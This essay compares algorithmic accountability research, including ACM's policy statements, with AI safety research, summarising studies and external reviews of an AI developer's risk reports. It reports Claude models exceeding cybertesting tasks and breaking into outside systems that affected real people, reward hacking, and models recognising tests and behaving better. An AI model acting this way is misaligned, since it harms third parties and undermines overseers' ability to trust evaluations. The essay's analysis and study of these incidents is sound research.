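ACM's policy committees also took positions on algorithms. Its US committee, USACM, issued a *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* in January 2017, and its European committee adopted it that May. Simson Garfinkel, Jeanna Matthews, Stuart Shapiro and Jonathan Smith presented the statement to ACM's members in Communications of the ACM later that year.

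The statement has seven principles:

- awareness of possible bias and harm
- access and redress for people whom a decision affects
- accountability
- explanation
- data provenance, meaning a record of where training data came from and how its builders collected it
- auditability
- validation and testing

Under the accountability principle, institutions answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. An employer could not escape responsibility for rejecting an applicant by blaming the computer, even if its hiring model was too complicated to understand. But the principle does not specify how to divide responsibility between the employer and the model's vendor, so the problem of many hands remains.

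By October 2018 USACM had become the ACM US Technology Policy Committee, and ACM had set up a European counterpart, according to the minutes of that month's ACM SIG Governing Board meeting. The two committees produced the successor, the *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, which ACM's Technology Policy Council released in October 2022. Matthews and the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates were its lead authors.

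The new statement has nine principles. It keeps accountability and transparency, pairs auditability with the right to contest a decision, and adds security and privacy, maintainability, minimising harm and limiting environmental impact. Another principle covers interpretability and explainability. The most demanding addition is "legitimacy and competency", which requires a system's builders to have relevant expertise, authority to deploy it and a scientific basis for its intended use. Software marketed as able to detect criminals from photographs of their faces would fail this principle even if its error rates were equal for every group, because there is no sound basis for the prediction.

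Neither statement binds companies or governments. Unlike ACM's code of ethics, though, both are aimed at institutions as well as individual professionals.

SIGCAS did not issue either statement. Its bylaws would have made that difficult, since it needs authorisation to represent ACM externally, but individual SIGCAS members may have contributed through the policy committees. USACM members were also among the developers and participants of the first AIES conference, according to ACM SIGAI's *FaceBook, Google, and Bias*.

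### What the records show about SIGCAS

There is little evidence that SIGCAS was involved with the two conferences. ACM SIGCAS's *Links* (2018), on the group's website, shows that it was following AI ethics in the year both conferences first met. The recommended articles included Joanna Bryson's argument about the moral status of intelligent systems and a paper on why a "big red button" for stopping an AI would come too late.

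SIGCAS later listed the 2022 FAccT meeting in Seoul among the events on its website, under the conference's old name. The same page advertises SMARTGREENS, an outside conference on smart cities and green technology, so a listing there doesn't prove sponsorship. By contrast, SIGCAS writes that it is "proud to sponsor" GoodIT. Michelle Trim's annual report for 2023–24 names only GoodIT and COMPASS as conferences SIGCAS sponsors.

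A SIG can sponsor a conference or grant it "in-cooperation" status, which lets the conference use ACM's name without making the SIG a financial sponsor. SIGCAS granted this status in 2019 to a conference on information systems for crisis response, as ISCRAM's *In-Cooperation with ACM* (2019) reports. SIGCAS could have made a similar agreement with FAccT or AIES.

The minutes of the October 2018 board meeting mention neither FAccT nor AIES, although both conferences had first met eight months earlier and Karla Carter attended for SIGCAS and Sven Koenig for SIGAI. This is weak evidence that SIGCAS played no part in them, because the board spent the day on matters such as student membership, publication policy and carbon offsets.

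SIGCAS's own reports for 2017 to 2022 would be better evidence, because SIGs often use their annual reports to name the conferences they cooperate with. ACM's *SIG Governing Board Annual Reports* lists a collection for each of those years. Until someone checks SIGCAS's entries, it remains possible that SIGCAS had a minor formal role in the early years of FAccT or AIES.

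## How does the accountability field differ from AI safety, and which criticisms do they share?

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially from accidents, misuse and loss of human control. It includes alignment, one of the topics in the first AIES call. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom, who warned that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into engineering problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The accountability field is largely the same as what Roytburg and Miller call AI ethics, which they say draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science.

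### Present and future harms

Accountability researchers mostly study harms that have already happened, such as a risk tool wrongly labelling a defendant dangerous. The best argument for this choice is that a researcher can count the errors, interview the people affected and check whether a remedy worked, which nobody can do for human extinction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, re-examined two forecasts of catastrophe and pointed out that both depend on a chain of events in which AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent and then turns out to have lethally wrong goals.

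Safety researchers answer that some harms would leave nobody able to learn from them. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price, a programme chair of the first AIES, replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument requires only a small probability of disaster, so doubts about a particular forecast do not refute it. But it does not settle how much money or attention an unlikely disaster deserves, which is most of what the two fields argue about.

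The start of El Louadi's chain has also become less hypothetical. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI could take over AI research work at the developer Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July 2026. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

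Some researchers work on both kinds of harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), an AIES paper, describes how existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent called it a misconception that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that accumulate slowly.

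### Causes and values

Accountability researchers usually look for the cause of a harm in institutions and their use of a system, while alignment researchers look in the system's own behaviour. Both approaches apply to an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

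The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. An accountability researcher would ask who made those choices and who answers to the people affected. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access as standard in such tests, which works regardless of why the model overstepped. But the model stayed within bounds in the other 34 runs, so the access made the harm possible but not inevitable. An alignment researcher would want to know why the model behaved differently in those runs, because a model that oversteps in a test may also do so in a job that requires internet access.

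Explanations of this kind can also serve a company's interests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did, and later walked this back. Helen Nissenbaum had worried about people blaming the computer. In this case the developer blamed the set-up instead of the computer, although people were responsible for the set-up too.

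The two fields also use the word "values" differently. Alignment researchers usually ask whether a system follows the values or instructions its developers intended, while accountability researchers ask who chose those values. A hiring model could do exactly what an employer intended and still be unfair to applicants, which is why value-sensitive design includes people who never use the software. But choosing fair goals is of little use if the trained system pursues different ones. Roytburg and Miller describe the two approaches as concerned with control and justice, and argue that they complement each other. The approaches can also conflict, because making a system more obedient makes it more important who controls it.

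### How separate are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, including FAccT and AIES. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching keywords came from that field's list. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both lists.

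Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

The 83.1% figure needs care, because 51% of those same authors had a mixed record. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own side. These rates imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two. Collaborations within a side therefore make up 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which leaves no room for a separate group of mixed authors. The calculation seems to have left them out or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, a headline about two closed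 communities fits poorly with the finding that half of the more active authors had worked on both subjects.

The study's claim that a few people connect the two fields is weaker than it first appears. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the share was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration would therefore exist in this network however its authors were divided between the fields. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of who reads whose work, since a safety researcher can learn from a FAccT paper without meeting its authors.

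In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what AI safety papers are about. They searched two databases for work on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and followed references from 11 influential papers. They ended the search on 1 November 2023 and selected 383 of almost 2,800 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers directly about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

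The review concluded that AI safety continues the older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and software safe, and that presenting it as a project about extinction drives away people who could contribute. This conclusion depends partly on which papers the search included. A paper on classifying noisy data can match the search term "robust" even if its authors have never thought of themselves as safety researchers. The review also left out online forums such as LessWrong and most unreviewed papers, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. It shows that a great deal of practical safety research exists, but not that people who call their field AI safety mostly do this kind of research.

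### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Many accountability researchers complain that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI already harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read nothing. They rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

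In the first experiment, the existential warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them, though this increase was weaker in the third experiment. The second experiment's result fits the complaint best. The warnings lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but after correction for multiple tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

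These are good experiments on what individuals think just after reading a few headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes, they cannot show how such headlines affect a foundation's budget or a government's plans for a summit. Warnings about extinction could leave public opinion unchanged and still affect which researchers ministers invite.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether fear of AI caused the investment in it, as the complaint assumes, because ChatGPT's release could explain both. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. It says the same of abstract talk that deals only with future systems and plays down the harms of existing ones.

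AI safety campaigners have their own reasons to talk about AI's present effects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not kept the public engaged, whereas people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Developers assessing themselves

Researchers in both fields object that AI developers assess their own systems and give outsiders too little access. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), argues that flaw reporting in general-purpose AI lags far behind that in software security. It proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone a flaw may affect. Such a system would help with the problem of many hands, since one flawed model can be used in many companies' products.

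On the safety side, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

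Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of its misalignment assessment. That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who read only that version would have been too reassured.

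Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review, but redacted nothing. METR got much more non-public data for its next project. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This is a more serious reason than protecting an ordinary trade secret, since a faster race could itself be dangerous. But readers still cannot check the conclusion against the evidence, just as they couldn't when Northpointe or AECL withheld information. METR did at least have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

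Access has improved. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese online newspaper that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk assessors, and that it had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The two fields still offer different remedies. Longpre and colleagues want rules that would protect any competent researcher who finds a flaw, whereas METR's access depends on an invitation. Neither creates a forum in Mark Bovens's sense, one that can demand an explanation.

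### Industry money and ties

Critics say both fields are too close to the companies they study. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, compared FAccT with medicine and public health, where companies have a conflict of interest when they fund evaluations of their own products. FAccT reviewed its sponsorship in 2023 and has a guideline that no single sponsor should provide more than 20% of it. This keeps the conference from depending on one company, but by itself it would allow five technology companies to provide all the sponsorship. Defenders of industry involvement can reply that companies have the data and systems researchers need, and that a conference without sponsors may have to charge more, which would keep out students and community groups.

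The corresponding criticism of AI safety concerns personal ties more than sponsorship. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that auditors' rules would probably force METR to withdraw, and that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. In METR's defence, it publishes these ties and has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence. Its agreement to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, although METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the summary. Disclosure lets readers discount METR's findings, but it does not give them a second evaluator with the same access.

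*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found that the conference's papers on accountability favoured self-governance over regulation, which critics might also see as a sign of industry influence. A more innocent explanation is that computer scientists can offer a company an auditing tool but cannot pass a law. The finding covers only the conference's early years, before ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act, and no newer count has turned up. There is no comparable figure for AI safety, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by risk and method rather than by attitude to regulation.

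### Measures that miss the point

Fairness measures can miss bias in the records they rely on, such as arrest data. AI safety has a similar problem with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general abilities, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

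Another weakness of safety tests is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own risk assessment. A credit-scoring formula cannot do this, but the company using it can behave better when it knows it is being tested.

Researchers in both fields can fairly reply that a flawed measure is often better than none. ProPublica's comparison of error rates did not settle what fairness requires, but it gave Northpointe much more to explain. Measures do more harm when a company uses a good score as a reason to stop looking for problems.

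### Narrow geography

*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 128 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 whose human participants came from identifiable countries. In 84% of the papers, all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. An American sample suits a study of American courts, but it is a poor guide to what people in Nairobi or Jakarta would consider a fair loan decision.

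For AI safety, the evidence is an argument rather than a count. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy groups in the global North for treating extinction as the most important risk while overlooking suffering elsewhere. But it also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate for the global South, and points to the misinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced before large language models existed. Extinction would affect every country, as a safety researcher could reply, but people in the global South still have little say over which risks the field studies or what chance of disaster is acceptable. The research on the divide is also geographically limited, since all of Hoes and Gilardi's participants lived in the United States or Britain.
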